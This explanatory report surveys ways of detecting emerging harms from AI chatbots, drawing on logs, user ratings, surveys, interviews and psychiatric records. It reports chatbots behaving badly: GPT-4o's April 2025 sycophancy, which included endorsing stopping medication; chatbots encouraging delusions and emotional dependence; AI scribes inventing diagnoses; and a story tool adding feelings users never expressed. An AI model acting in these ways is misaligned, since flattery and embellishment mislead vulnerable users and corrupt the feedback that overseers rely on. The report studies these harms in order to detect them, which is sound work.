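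Donated logs can cover months of a person's life, so they show how a delusion developed, which a single chat can't. But they lack a comparison group of users who came to no harm. The researchers point out that their categories also appear in conversations that aren't delusional, and nobody outside the companies knows how often chatbots claim to be sentient to unharmed users. A company could find out by running the researchers' public software on a random sample of its own conversations.

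People who donate a log, like those who send a report, must already believe that a chatbot did harm. Ruth wouldn't have donated hers.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic can study conversations without waiting for volunteers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs of "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave people with false beliefs, lead them to adopt moral judgements that aren't really their own, or get them to act against their own values.

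The researchers extended Clio by running classifiers before it. A small language model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A more powerful model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion and for warning signs such as emotional attachment and vulnerability. The researchers then used clustering to find what the conversations at each level had in common.

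The most common severe problem was the potential for distorting beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In roughly 1 in 300, the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis. The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall average is a poor guide to the rate among people who use Claude for personal advice.

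Human raters checked some of the ratings, and over 95% of the model's were within one level of theirs. However, a moderate case that the model rated severe would still be within one level, and a small number of such errors could change a figure of 0.076% considerably. The screening step also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not precise estimates.

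The clusters added detail that the ratings lacked. In one, people had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how long to wait before sending each one. Another showed that the classifier meant to find people who treated Claude as their master had mistakenly picked up people who made Claude call *them* "master". Clustering conversations after classifying them can therefore reveal something unexpected, but only within categories the researchers chose beforehand.

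It is harder to establish whether the distortion really happened. Sharma and colleagues found evidence that people had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In some of the latter, people had sent a message that Claude wrote and then returned to say things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think their figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may not tell the chatbot.

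The study also treated each conversation separately. Its attachment scale describes "pleasant routines" as mild, so Ruth's chats would probably be rated mild every evening for three months. The researchers concentrated on moderate and severe cases. Nobody would see that the routine had replaced her friends, because no single conversation contains that information.

### How users rated these conversations

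Anthropic keeps user-rated conversations longer than others, so Sharma and colleagues used over 500,000 of them to study trends from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. That was soon after Anthropic released new models, but the increase was gradual, and the researchers could not identify the cause. Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes over time and so received fewer thumbs-down ratings for them. Other problems would then make up a larger share of rated conversations even if they were no more common across all conversations.

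Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, across all three kinds of distortion. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations where they appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Ratings were well below average only where users had acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that weren't really theirs, and in those conversations they often expressed regret.

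So ratings seem to work for experiential harms, which users can recognise and feel bad about. For harms that users don't recognise, a high rating is no evidence of safety and may even be weak evidence of harm. The data can't show whether these users would have preferred a more cautious reply, because nobody offered them one.

### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

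The training was part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding replies that score well on several measures, and for this update it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new model then did generally well on the company's standard pre-release tests, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update, and their ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these vague doubts because the test results and user data were favourable, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

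The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints soon spread online. Dai and colleagues, in their paper on aggregated reporting, describe posts in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed the idea that the Earth is flat. Some people noticed that ChatGPT had become worse at quantitative tasks. Others gave it ridiculous prompts to see how it would respond. VentureBeat (2025) also mentions widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

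By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day, and the whole episode lasted less than a week.

Dai and colleagues think the public posts made a difference because so many people were visibly complaining about the same thing. OpenAI says it was also monitoring usage and feedback inside the product that weekend, so it may have noticed the problem without them. It doesn't say in its account which evidence was decisive. But the ratings from the test group had been misleading, while the testers' remarks and the public posts had correctly indicated a problem.

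A thumbs-up shows only that a user liked a reply, and users may like replies that could harm them, such as being told that it is brave to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had also used ratings to train the model and then relied partly on ratings to test it, so a good test result was no longer an independent check.

A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed its focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people tire of after a week, but not in the case of Ruth, who has enjoyed her chatbot for three months.

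The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them, and to block releases over qualitative concerns even when the numbers look good. The last promise is the most relevant to emerging harms, because the tests for sycophancy came only after the problem was widely known. OpenAI also admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had their conversations all along but had not made that use a primary focus.

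### Doctors' comments on an AI scribe

Unlike a thumbs-down, a written comment can explain what went wrong. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments from doctors in a large US hospital system who were using an AI scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the medical notes. These comments gave the hospital system, a customer of the scribe's maker, its own evidence about the product.

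The scribe covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors between June 2024 and October 2025. Doctors wrote comments on 467 of those appointments, less than 1%. Only 55 doctors wrote any comments, and one of them wrote 151, almost a third of the total.

The researchers set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety and used software to group the other 390. The largest group (72 comments, 18.5%) was about medication problems, including misspelt drug names, wrong doses and unclear instructions for gradually reducing a dose. In other groups, doctors complained that the scribe had confused the patient with a relative in the room, invented diagnoses, or left out a discussion about the risks of surgery. Developers can investigate specific faults like these, and hospitals can warn their staff about them in the meantime.

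A group of 67 comments about sleep medicine seems to reflect one sleep specialist's habit of commenting often. The comments show that the scribe made mistakes in that field, but not that it made more there than in other fields. Dai and colleagues therefore treat all of the results as signals rather than rates. The 72 comments on medication amount to about 1 per 700 appointments, but the real error rate could be much higher because a busy doctor may correct a wrong dose without leaving a comment.

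The software also handled unusual comments poorly. On the first run, it labelled 148 of the 467 comments as noise because they didn't fit any group, although some clearly described safety problems. Removing the irrelevant comments and running it again produced clearer groups. Anyone looking for new harms should read the "noise" first, which would take perhaps an hour for 148 short comments.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how a project team followed up each comment on another AI scribe, Hyperscribe. Users submitted at least 107 comments in about three months, and the team linked each to an investigation and recorded the outcome. Sometimes the team changed the software, for instance to distinguish past medication orders from current ones, and sometimes it found that the scribe was working as intended but the doctor had expected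 something else. Other problems needed longer investigation, such as the mixing of data from different patients, which had no clear cause and deserves attention even if only one comment reports it.

Doctors are unusually good at this kind of reporting. They check the notes as part of their job, they know what the patient said, and they can see an error within minutes. A chatbot user asking about an unfamiliar subject often can't tell that the answer is wrong, and Ruth's problem doesn't involve a wrong answer.

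### Beyond the company's own records

The companies have good reason to rely on logs. A conversation is recorded whether or not the user thinks anything is wrong, so logs avoid the self-selection that affects complaints, support groups and Reddit posts. They also preserve the exact words and times, which people forget. Logs can also reveal rarer harms. A harm visible in 1 in 10,000 conversations should appear in about 150 of 1.5 million, whereas a research team that collects 2,000 stories will probably hear nothing about a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people.

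This argument applies only to some of a company's own users. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results. Sharma and colleagues had a random sample of conversations for one week in December. Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations sooner than rated ones, so for the trend over a year they had to use conversations that people had chosen to rate, which reintroduced self-selection.

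Logs also end when the user closes the app. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't show how conversations affect the real world. If Ruth's chatbot suggests calling a friend and she says she will, the conversation looks like a success even if she never calls. The company could interview her to find out, but it would first need a reason to choose her.

Ruth's sister appears in the logs only if Ruth mentions her. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact, who would be notified when the user might need support. These notifications would go from the company to the family, but the announcement doesn't mention a way for the sister to tell the company about the missed dinners.

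People also use more than one product. If Ruth moved to a rival chatbot in April, the first company would see her sessions shrink from three hours to nothing and might conclude that she had recovered. The second would see a new user who talked a lot from the start, and would have no record of how she behaved before. Combining the two records might reveal what had happened, but companies have little reason to share them. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, Reiter complains that usage data and feedback on health chatbots go only to the vendors, who treat the information as commercially sensitive.

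Several developers publish their models for anyone to download. When people run one on their own computer, the developer receives no messages for its classifiers to flag or its staff to read. These users may include people who want to discuss things that a commercial chatbot would refuse to discuss, or who fear a leak. If such a model encouraged a user's delusions, the only log would be on that user's computer, and anyone else would learn of the harm only from the user, a relative or a doctor.

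## Surveys, interviews and health records

Researchers can look for harms themselves instead of waiting for users, relatives or doctors to report them. Surveys reach people who would never fill in a report form, and interviewers can ask people to explain their answers. The doctors' notes in health records sometimes mention a chatbot even though nobody asked the doctor to look for one. Researchers used all three methods on a large scale in 2025 and 2026 and found a lot of harm, but some of their figures differ by more than a factor of 100.

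### What a random sample adds

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, with the Alan Turing Institute, is a good example of a careful survey. In late 2024, they invited 5,650 members of a randomly recruited panel, and 3,513 (62%) took part. They included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, because surveys often include too few of them.

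A random sample lets researchers estimate what share of a population has experienced a harm. The researchers asked about four kinds of online content that AI may have generated: scams, deepfakes, false information, and material promoting violence, abuse or hate. About 67% of respondents said they had experienced at least one of these a few times. The survey didn't rely on complaints, so it included people who had been scammed and told no one.

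But the survey could detect only those four harms. Ruth might have answered every question truthfully without revealing that she had stopped going to dinner. A sample of this size also has only about a 30% chance of including anyone with a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people. For each of the four harms, at least 20% of people didn't know whether AI was responsible for what they had seen.

Many surveys described as nationally representative don't start from a random sample. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. The sample matched the UK population on age, gender and region, but 59% had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. The survey would have missed many people who struggle with technology, and they may run into different problems.

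Such surveys can still help estimate exposure. Enock and Margetts found that 31% of people who used chatbots at least weekly used them for personal and emotional support. Calculating how often these conversations go wrong requires an estimate of how many people have them.

### Asking people whether a chatbot has hurt them

Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* describes a survey of 2,000 UK adults that the polling company Censuswide ran for the charity in October and November 2025. In the survey, 37% said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of these, 11% said that chatbots had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or delusions. The same share reported receiving harmful information about suicide, and 9% said that using a chatbot had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm.

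The 11% figure for psychosis represents about 80 people, or 4% of everyone in the survey. OpenAI's classifiers flagged possible signs of psychosis or mania in only 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week. The 11% covers a longer period and only people who had turned to chatbots for support, but it still seems too high to take literally.

Some respondents may have misunderstood the question, though the charity's announcement doesn't give its exact wording. People commonly say that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it makes things up, so some may have meant the chatbot's hallucinations, not their own. Others may have ticked boxes carelessly. If 5% of the chatbot users ticked this one by mistake, they would account for 37 of the roughly 80 cases. Careless answers matter most for rare harms, just as a classifier's false alarms do. The charity could have checked by asking everyone who ticked the box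 to describe in a sentence or two what happened.

Two-thirds of the same group also found chatbots helpful, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential mental health crisis. Respondents could have exaggerated these benefits too, but a form that covers only harms would not have recorded them.

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking what people did instead of whether they were harmed. The non-profit West Health and the polling firm Gallup surveyed over 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 11% said it had given advice they believed was unsafe. That figure leaves out anyone who followed unsafe advice without realising it. But Gallup also estimates that about 14 million American adults have skipped a visit to a healthcare provider after using AI. People can report a skipped visit whether or not they think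 it was a mistake.

A survey would suit Ruth because she wouldn't need to see any connection between her chatbot use and her social life. If its designers thought to ask about friends, it could record how often she had eaten with them in the past month and how many hours she had spent with a chatbot. If heavy users saw their friends less, researchers would have a signal, though they wouldn't know whether the heavy use or the reduced contact came first.

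Surveys can also ask about other people. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, 13.7% of respondents in a roughly representative global sample said they had seen AI distort a close friend's or partner's sense of reality. The share of people affected could be much lower, because each respondent can report on several others. If every respondent has ten close friends and partners and notices every case, about 1.5% of people would need to be affected to produce that figure, or about 2.9% if each has five. A survey that asks this question should therefore also ask how many close friends and partners the respondent has.

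Questions about opinions are less useful for finding harm. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found in June 2026 that 39% of US adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, while 19% thought the opposite. Many respondents may have been thinking of news stories rather than anyone they knew.

### Claude interviews 81,000 people

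Researchers who ask open questions don't need a list of harms, but interviewing tens of thousands of people used to be too expensive. Anthropic built Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which its chatbot Claude conducts the interviews, and first tested it on 1,250 professionals. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part during one week in December 2025. The 80,508 people who took part lived in 159 countries and used 70 languages.

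Claude asked interviewees what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision. It also asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against their vision or values, and chose follow-up questions based on their answers. Other versions of Claude then sorted the interviews into categories, and one interview could count towards several concerns.

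The most common concern was unreliability (27%), followed by effects on jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%). About 11% raised wellbeing and dependency, a category that includes isolation and preferring AI companions to people, and 11% worried that AI was too agreeable or encouraged delusions.

These figures combine fears with experiences. For five harms, Anthropic separated people who had experienced or observed the harm themselves from those who only expected it:

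| Harm discussed | Had seen it | Expected it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliable answers that lead to bad decisions | 29% | 8% |
| Time savings that prove illusory | 17% | 1% |
| Declining ability to think for oneself | 8% | 9% |
| Emotional dependence | 5% | 7% |
| Loss of work or income | 4% | 14% |

The 5% for emotional dependence is about 4,000 people, far more than the 237 submissions to the Human Line Project's form. People chose whether to take the interview, so the 5% isn't a rate for all Claude users. The question about concerns was about how AI might develop, which invites predictions more than stories. Asking about a particular event, as SenseMaker prompts do, would probably have produced more first-hand accounts.

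Even so, one South Korean user described something close to Ruth's situation. When a friendship became strained, the user talked to Claude more and the friend less, and concluded, "That's how I lost that friend." None of the main questions was about friends. An open interview can therefore reveal this kind of harm, at least once the person has recognised it.

If Claude had interviewed Ruth in March, when she was still enjoying her evenings, it would probably have recorded her as someone who had benefited from emotional support. About 13% of people said they had experienced this benefit. If any of them had also dropped their friends, nobody would know unless they mentioned it or Claude asked.

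People also seem to notice some harms more readily in others than in themselves. Among students, 16% reported signs that AI was weakening their ability to think, while 24% of teachers reported such signs, presumably in their students. In the Human Line reports, relatives similarly mentioned isolation much more often than users did. But the teachers and students weren't describing the same classrooms, and each teacher sees many students, which could also explain why the teachers' figure was higher.

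In SenseMaker, people interpret their own stories, whereas here Claude chose the categories that applied to what interviewees said. This would be easy to change. The interviewer could end by summarising the person's main concern, asking whether the summary was right, and then asking them to place the experience on a scale. To detect emerging harms, researchers would also need to read interviews that fit the categories badly. A category as broad as "wellbeing and dependency" could contain several new harms.

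### When a company interviews its own users

Anthropic can reach people whom outside researchers would struggle to find, including users who rarely leave home. It can also change the product in response to what they say. But, as Anthropic acknowledges, it reached active users who had found Claude useful enough to keep using it. Someone who gave up Claude after a breakdown would be unlikely to see the invitation, and Ruth's sister wouldn't receive one unless she had an account.

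People described their hopes first, which may also have encouraged them to emphasise benefits. Anthropic argues that the interview's structure alone can't explain the links between hopes and fears, because those links would then be about equally strong. Instead, people who valued emotional support were about three times as likely as others to worry about dependence, while the link between hopes and fears about money was much weaker. This is a reasonable argument that the links are real, but people may still have left out some serious harms.

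Another problem is that the interviewer is a version of the product. The South Korean user told Claude that they had "talked more with you", as if the interviewer were the same Claude that had replaced the friend. Some people may be more open with a familiar chatbot than with a stranger, but others may soften their criticism, and someone with delusions about Claude might give it the answers they think it wants. Anthropic could estimate the effect by randomly assigning some users to a human interviewer or an unfamiliar chatbot.

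The company also decides what outsiders see. It removed the names of other companies' AI products, so readers can't tell whether a harm is concentrated in one of them. Many people may not want to rely on a developer's account of its own users. In a later survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

### A taxonomy built from experience

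A much smaller study looked specifically for psychological harm before "AI psychosis" became a familiar phrase. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) argued that existing lists of AI risks were less able to uncover new risks because they relied on earlier literature and established theories. Between July and September 2024, the researchers, several of whom worked at Microsoft, surveyed 283 people who had experienced mental health problems and said that a chatbot had affected them badly.

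Participants each described up to three incidents and answered questions about what the chatbot did, how it affected them, what was going on in their lives at the time and what might have helped. They therefore did part of the interpretation themselves, though in words rather than by marking a scale.

The researchers analysed 290 incidents. Two researchers read about a quarter of the responses and drafted categories, which four researchers then refined by merging and splitting them. The resulting taxonomy has 19 harmful AI behaviours, 21 psychological effects and 15 kinds of personal context. The psychological effects include damage to people's sense of identity as well as more familiar mental health problems. Seven people with experience of mental health problems later reviewed the taxonomy in three workshops.

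Including context was a good decision, because the same reply can affect people differently. Advice on eating less might be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone recovering from an eating disorder. A list of bad replies wouldn't show this unless it also included who received them.

The effects interfered with daily activities in 51% of the incidents. They lasted a few weeks in 28% and up to a year or more in 8%.

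Recruiting only people who had been harmed was an efficient way to collect different kinds of harm, because a random sample would have included many people with nothing to report. But the study can't show how common any of the harms are, and its entry requirements would have excluded Ruth, who didn't think her chatbot had affected her badly. Most participants came from UserTesting, a website that paid them about $10, so some may have exaggerated a minor annoyance to qualify. The researchers stopped recruiting through Prolific because of poor-quality responses.

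No later study appears to have extended the taxonomy by collecting new accounts. Much of the later research starts from harms that have already been named. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), for example, uses real cases to model addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 articles, including work on dependency and on chatbots that reinforce delusions. Repeating the 2024 survey every year and looking for incidents that don't fit the 21 effects would be an inexpensive way to search for new effects.

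### Searching psychiatric notes

Østergaard, the Danish professor who warned about chatbots and delusions in 2023, and two colleagues searched the electronic notes on everyone who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The search covered 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients.

The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variations and misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. Only 181 notes, on 126 patients, contained any of these terms. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and then settled their disagreements. They concluded that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with a chatbot having harmed the patient's mental health.

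Delusions were the most common, with 11 patients. Six cases mainly involved suicidal behaviour or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. The others included mania, obsessions or compulsions, depression and anxiety. The notes also described 32 patients whose use of chatbots might have helped them, such as for companionship or to learn about their illness.

The researchers searched for mentions of the product instead of the harm, which is a good way to look for emerging harms. If they had searched only for "delusion" near "ChatGPT", they would have missed most of the 38. Their own instructions included examples of harms, such as a patient using a chatbot to count calories obsessively, but the search would also have found a note about a harm nobody had thought of, if the doctor mentioned the chatbot.

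Doctors probably left most chatbot use out of their notes. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people had used chatbots for mental health. These surveys cover other countries and groups, and chatbots were less popular early in the Danish study. But if only 5% of the Danish patients had used one for mental health, that would still be about 2,700 people, over 20 times the 126 whose notes mentioned a chatbot for any reason.

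Cases can go unrecorded for several reasons. The service didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots. Some patients may not have seen a reason to mention them, while others may have hidden their use. The Collective Intelligence Project found that people who scored higher on a test for delusional thinking were more likely to hide from family and therapists how much they used AI (a moderate correlation of 0.42). *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, reports that some patients disclose that they use one but not what they tell it. A doctor who hears only that a patient "uses ChatGPT" may not think it worth writing down.

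The search itself would also have missed cases where the note mentioned only "an AI", "an app" or Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Character.AI was involved in 15 of the 185 usable Human Line reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed.

The 38 cases amount to 0.07% of the patients. This matches OpenAI's figure only by coincidence, since the Danish figure covers several kinds of harm over almost three years among psychiatric patients, many of whom may never have used a chatbot. The notes also do not show that a chatbot caused any of the harm.

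Reiter thinks data from healthcare providers are probably the best way to get representative figures on harm to patients. These data avoid the self-selection of a complaint form, but the Danish notes contain only what doctors heard and chose to record. The figures would be much more useful if every patient had answered a standard question about chatbots.

A rising number of notes is also hard to interpret. Aarhus University describes a clear increase in entries about potentially harmful chatbot use. Harm may have become more common, but more patients were also using chatbots, and more doctors may have started asking about them. Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) reports that the British charity received no safeguarding concerns about AI before 2026, but that AI accounted for nearly 10% of all its safeguarding concerns from January to early July that year. The Danish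 notes already contained cases by June 2025, so Mind's records were probably slow to reveal the problem.

Privacy rules also limit what others can learn from such records. The Danish researchers could not describe individual cases or give exact numbers for groups of fewer than five, because someone might have recognised the patients. An unfamiliar harm would probably first appear in one or two patients, and the researchers would have to leave out the details that made it unusual.

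### Comparison with volunteered accounts

The Danish notes support the volunteered accounts of delusions. Doctors wrote the notes for other purposes, and all of them predate the Human Line Project's form, which opened in August 2025. They can't show how common the problem is, but they make it much harder to dismiss the volunteered accounts as a product of publicity or lawsuits.

However, delusions are less prominent in sources that don't rely on people choosing to report harm. They were the main problem in 29% of the Danish cases, whereas raters found them in 55% of the usable Human Line reports. In Anthropic's interviews, people talked much more about wrong answers and wasted time. People rarely join a support group over such everyday problems, so anyone relying on volunteered accounts would underestimate them.

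The sources also differ on who seems to be at risk. Everyone in the Danish study was a psychiatric patient, and everyone in Chandra and colleagues' survey had experience of mental health problems. But few of the people who reported on themselves to the Human Line Project had an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. The Danish study can't show whether chatbots cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, partly because it covers only people who reached psychiatric care. Clinics could help answer this by asking every patient with a first episode of psychosis when they began using chatbots and when their symptoms started, then asking similar people without psychosis about their chatbot use over the same period.

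## Experiments and direct comparisons between ways of collecting reports

The Danish psychiatric notes and the Human Line reports describe different people in different circumstances, so comparing them can't show how much the method affected the results. To measure that effect, researchers have to change only the way they ask, or use two methods on the same people or the same harm. The studies that come closest are mostly from medicine and social media. They show that how people are asked strongly affects how much they report, but they don't test whether stories reveal more new harms from AI than other methods.

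### Open questions and checklists

Drug trial staff can ask participants an open question, such as "How have you been feeling?", or go through a list of symptoms. Cochrane's *Questioning clinical trial participants about their health* summarises a review of studies that compared such methods. Where the reviewers could calculate a ratio, the share of participants who reported at least one problem was 12% to 64% as high with open questions as with checklists.

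*How experiences become data* describes two trials of malaria and HIV drugs that used a general question, a checklist and in-depth interviews. Participants reported more problems with the checklist than with the general question, and in the interviews they reported problems they hadn't mentioned either time. They had left these out because they forgot them, thought them too minor or irrelevant to mention, or were afraid to report them. The researchers concluded that no checklist could be long enough to prompt people about everything.

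However, a longer list of complaints is not always a better source of signals. The extra information didn't change which events the staff blamed on the drugs. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* warns that direct questions may bring in more trivial symptoms, in which case the problems people volunteer may matter more medically.

Asking about specific symptoms can uncover harms that broader questions miss. In a survey of hospital patients, questions about four areas of care (existing medicines, new medicines, surgery and tests) identified 540 harmful events. Questions about 11 specific symptoms and conditions then identified another 300. According to *Four Care Domains Associated with Adverse Events*, 148 of these additional events were effects of surgery, including 49 cases of nerve damage. Patients had mentioned 141 events when asked about surgery directly.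 Another 79 of the additional events, such as falls and infections, didn't belong to any of the four areas.

Chatbot users might likewise mention cancelled plans if a researcher asked about them directly, but in response to an open question they might describe only a good risotto.

But the UK drug regulator could include electric shock sensations from paroxetine withdrawal in its questionnaire only because patients and doctors had already described them in their own words. Researchers looking for emerging harms could ask the open question before showing the list, so that the list doesn't influence the story. They could then add anything unexpected from the stories to the next version of the list.

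### A chatbot that helps people write their stories

Many people find it hard to write about an experience, and an empty text box gives them no help. *Micro-narratives* tested a tool that divides the work between the storyteller and a chain of language-model prompts:

1. A chatbot asks a fixed set of questions about the experience, such as what happened and how the person reacted.
2. A language model extracts the answers and combines them into three versions of a short story, which differ in tone.
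3. The person chooses the version that sounds most like them and can ask for changes.

The researchers first tried the tool with 100 people aged 18 to 20. They used invented stories about bad experiences on social media because they didn't yet know how the model would respond to real distress. About 90% of the participants, who made up the stories themselves, found the tool quite or very helpful for expressing the experience. Another 30 people tested it over two weeks and suggested changes, mainly to the chatbot's tone.

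In the main experiment, 254 people from the UK, all in the same age group, described real experiences using both the chatbot and an ordinary text box, in random order. After trying only their first method, those who used the chatbot rated it about 22 points higher for helping them express the experience than those who used the text box rated theirs, apparently on a 100-point scale. They also rated it as less difficult, but only by about 6 points.

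After trying both, people had to say which was better in various ways. The paper reports the results as odds, which are easier to understand as percentages:

| Which method was better at this? | Odds in favour of the chatbot | Share choosing the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping them make sense of the experience | 6.08 | 86% |
| Making the experience easy to capture | 4.57 | 82% |
| Capturing their own voice | 1.79 | 64% |

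Over a third of people thought the text box captured their voice better. Privacy concerns were about 22 points higher for the chatbot, but people were still more likely to recommend it to friends.

These are ratings of how the two methods felt to use. The paper doesn't compare the content of the stories, so it can't show whether the chatbot helped people describe more harms, or less familiar ones. Researchers could test this by having coders label the harms in both sets of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They would first need to remove differences in style, since coders could easily recognise the chatbot's prose.

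A more serious problem is that the model can add things the participant didn't say. In the first pilot, one participant wrote that an experience had made them feel "sad and lazy", and the model added that they felt they weren't living up to their potential. It did this mostly when people gave very short answers. More than ten participants liked how it expanded on what they had written, while two complained about exaggerations or additions.

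A participant in the second pilot said the story expressed what they had been thinking, but that "prior to reading it I hadn't really realised it". The model may have helped this person recognise a real feeling, or it may have suggested one that seemed plausible. The participant's approval doesn't show which happened, because people would approve the story in either case.

This could create a false signal. Suppose Ruth types "stayed in, talked to the chatbot", and the model adds that she is starting to depend on the chatbot. If the model adds something similar to 40 other short answers, an analyst will find a cluster of people worried about dependence, though none of them mentioned it. The researchers note that the tool can store what people typed as well as the finished story. An analyst should look for patterns in the typed answers and use the finished stories only to help interpret them.

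The fixed questions also limit what the tool can find. *Youth Perspectives on Social Media Harms* used the method to collect 901 stories from people aged 18 to 22 in the UK and US. The researchers sorted the harms into four types by source: other people's behaviour, the user's own behaviour, content, and platform features. The study shows that the method can work at scale, but its examples, such as cyberbullying, scams and compulsive use, are familiar. It also had no comparison group to show what people would have reported in a simple text box.

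Some tools go further and merge several people's accounts. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 2,480 comments about school boundaries into 124 first-person stories, each combining several comments on a common theme. People then checked the stories. This is a reasonable way to tell a community what its members think, but merging comments could easily hide a single unusual experience. The stories linked to the original comments, but only 12% of users opened any of the links.

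### Imagining harms instead of reporting them

Stories can also help people think of harms before a product exists. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, to describe the possible benefits and harms of a healthcare AI system. One group did so without reading any stories. Another first read two invented stories about the system, one positive and one negative. The third discussed such stories with AI characters playing experts.

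The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm. In the group without stories, 79.1% of the answers fell into three types: damage to health or wellbeing (32.3%), loss of a service or benefit (24.2%) and privacy violations (22.6%). The paper's abstract attributes the whole 79.1% to privacy and wellbeing, but those two types account for 54.9%.

Zhao and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy:

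H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in type i. Entropy is zero if all the answers are of one type, and rises as they spread more evenly over more types. It was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with stories and discussion. Raising 2 to the power of each figure gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same entropy, which is about 5, 8 and 13.

This is a large difference, but participants may have taken some of their answers from the stories. In one story, an AI system labels a construction worker as at high risk of diabetes because he takes few steps. His doctor ignores his explanation that his job is physically demanding, and, according to the story, the system failed to consider his cultural background. A reader who then lists cultural harm may be repeating the story. The two story groups also saw five extra tutorial slides on using stories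 to think about harm. The coders agreed only moderately on how to classify the harms (a kappa of 0.44).

Even if stories make people more imaginative, the harms people imagine might never happen, and a wider range of ideas may just contain more mistakes. A report is evidence that something may have happened to a particular person, and investigators can ask for dates or look at the conversation. Østergaard's 2023 suggestion that chatbots could feed delusions was a good hypothesis, and relatives and doctors later reported actual cases.

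Imagined harms can still help a team decide what to ask. The team could have people read stories and list possible harms, then use the list to improve its checklist or signifiers. It should collect real experiences from different people, because those who have just read about isolation may be more likely to describe their own lives as isolated.

### Mozilla's research on YouTube

Mozilla has studied YouTube's recommendations using people's stories, then reports linked to viewing data, and finally an experiment. Its work shows what each method can add.

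In September 2019, Mozilla asked newsletter subscribers and Twitter users for stories about recommendations leading them to bizarre or dangerous videos. According to *About YouTube Regrets*, Mozilla gave no specific guidance on what counted. It received hundreds of stories in five languages within two weeks and published 28. In one story, a person watched a video about Vikings and was then offered videos about white supremacy. A parent described a ten-year-old girl who had looked for dance videos, found ones promoting extreme diets, and begun to restrict what she ate and drank.

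Mozilla couldn't verify the stories, chose the most representative and alarming ones, and called them "anecdotes, not rigorous data". The stories suggested several specific problems to investigate, but they couldn't show that recommendations were worse than other ways of finding videos, because Mozilla had asked for stories about recommendations.

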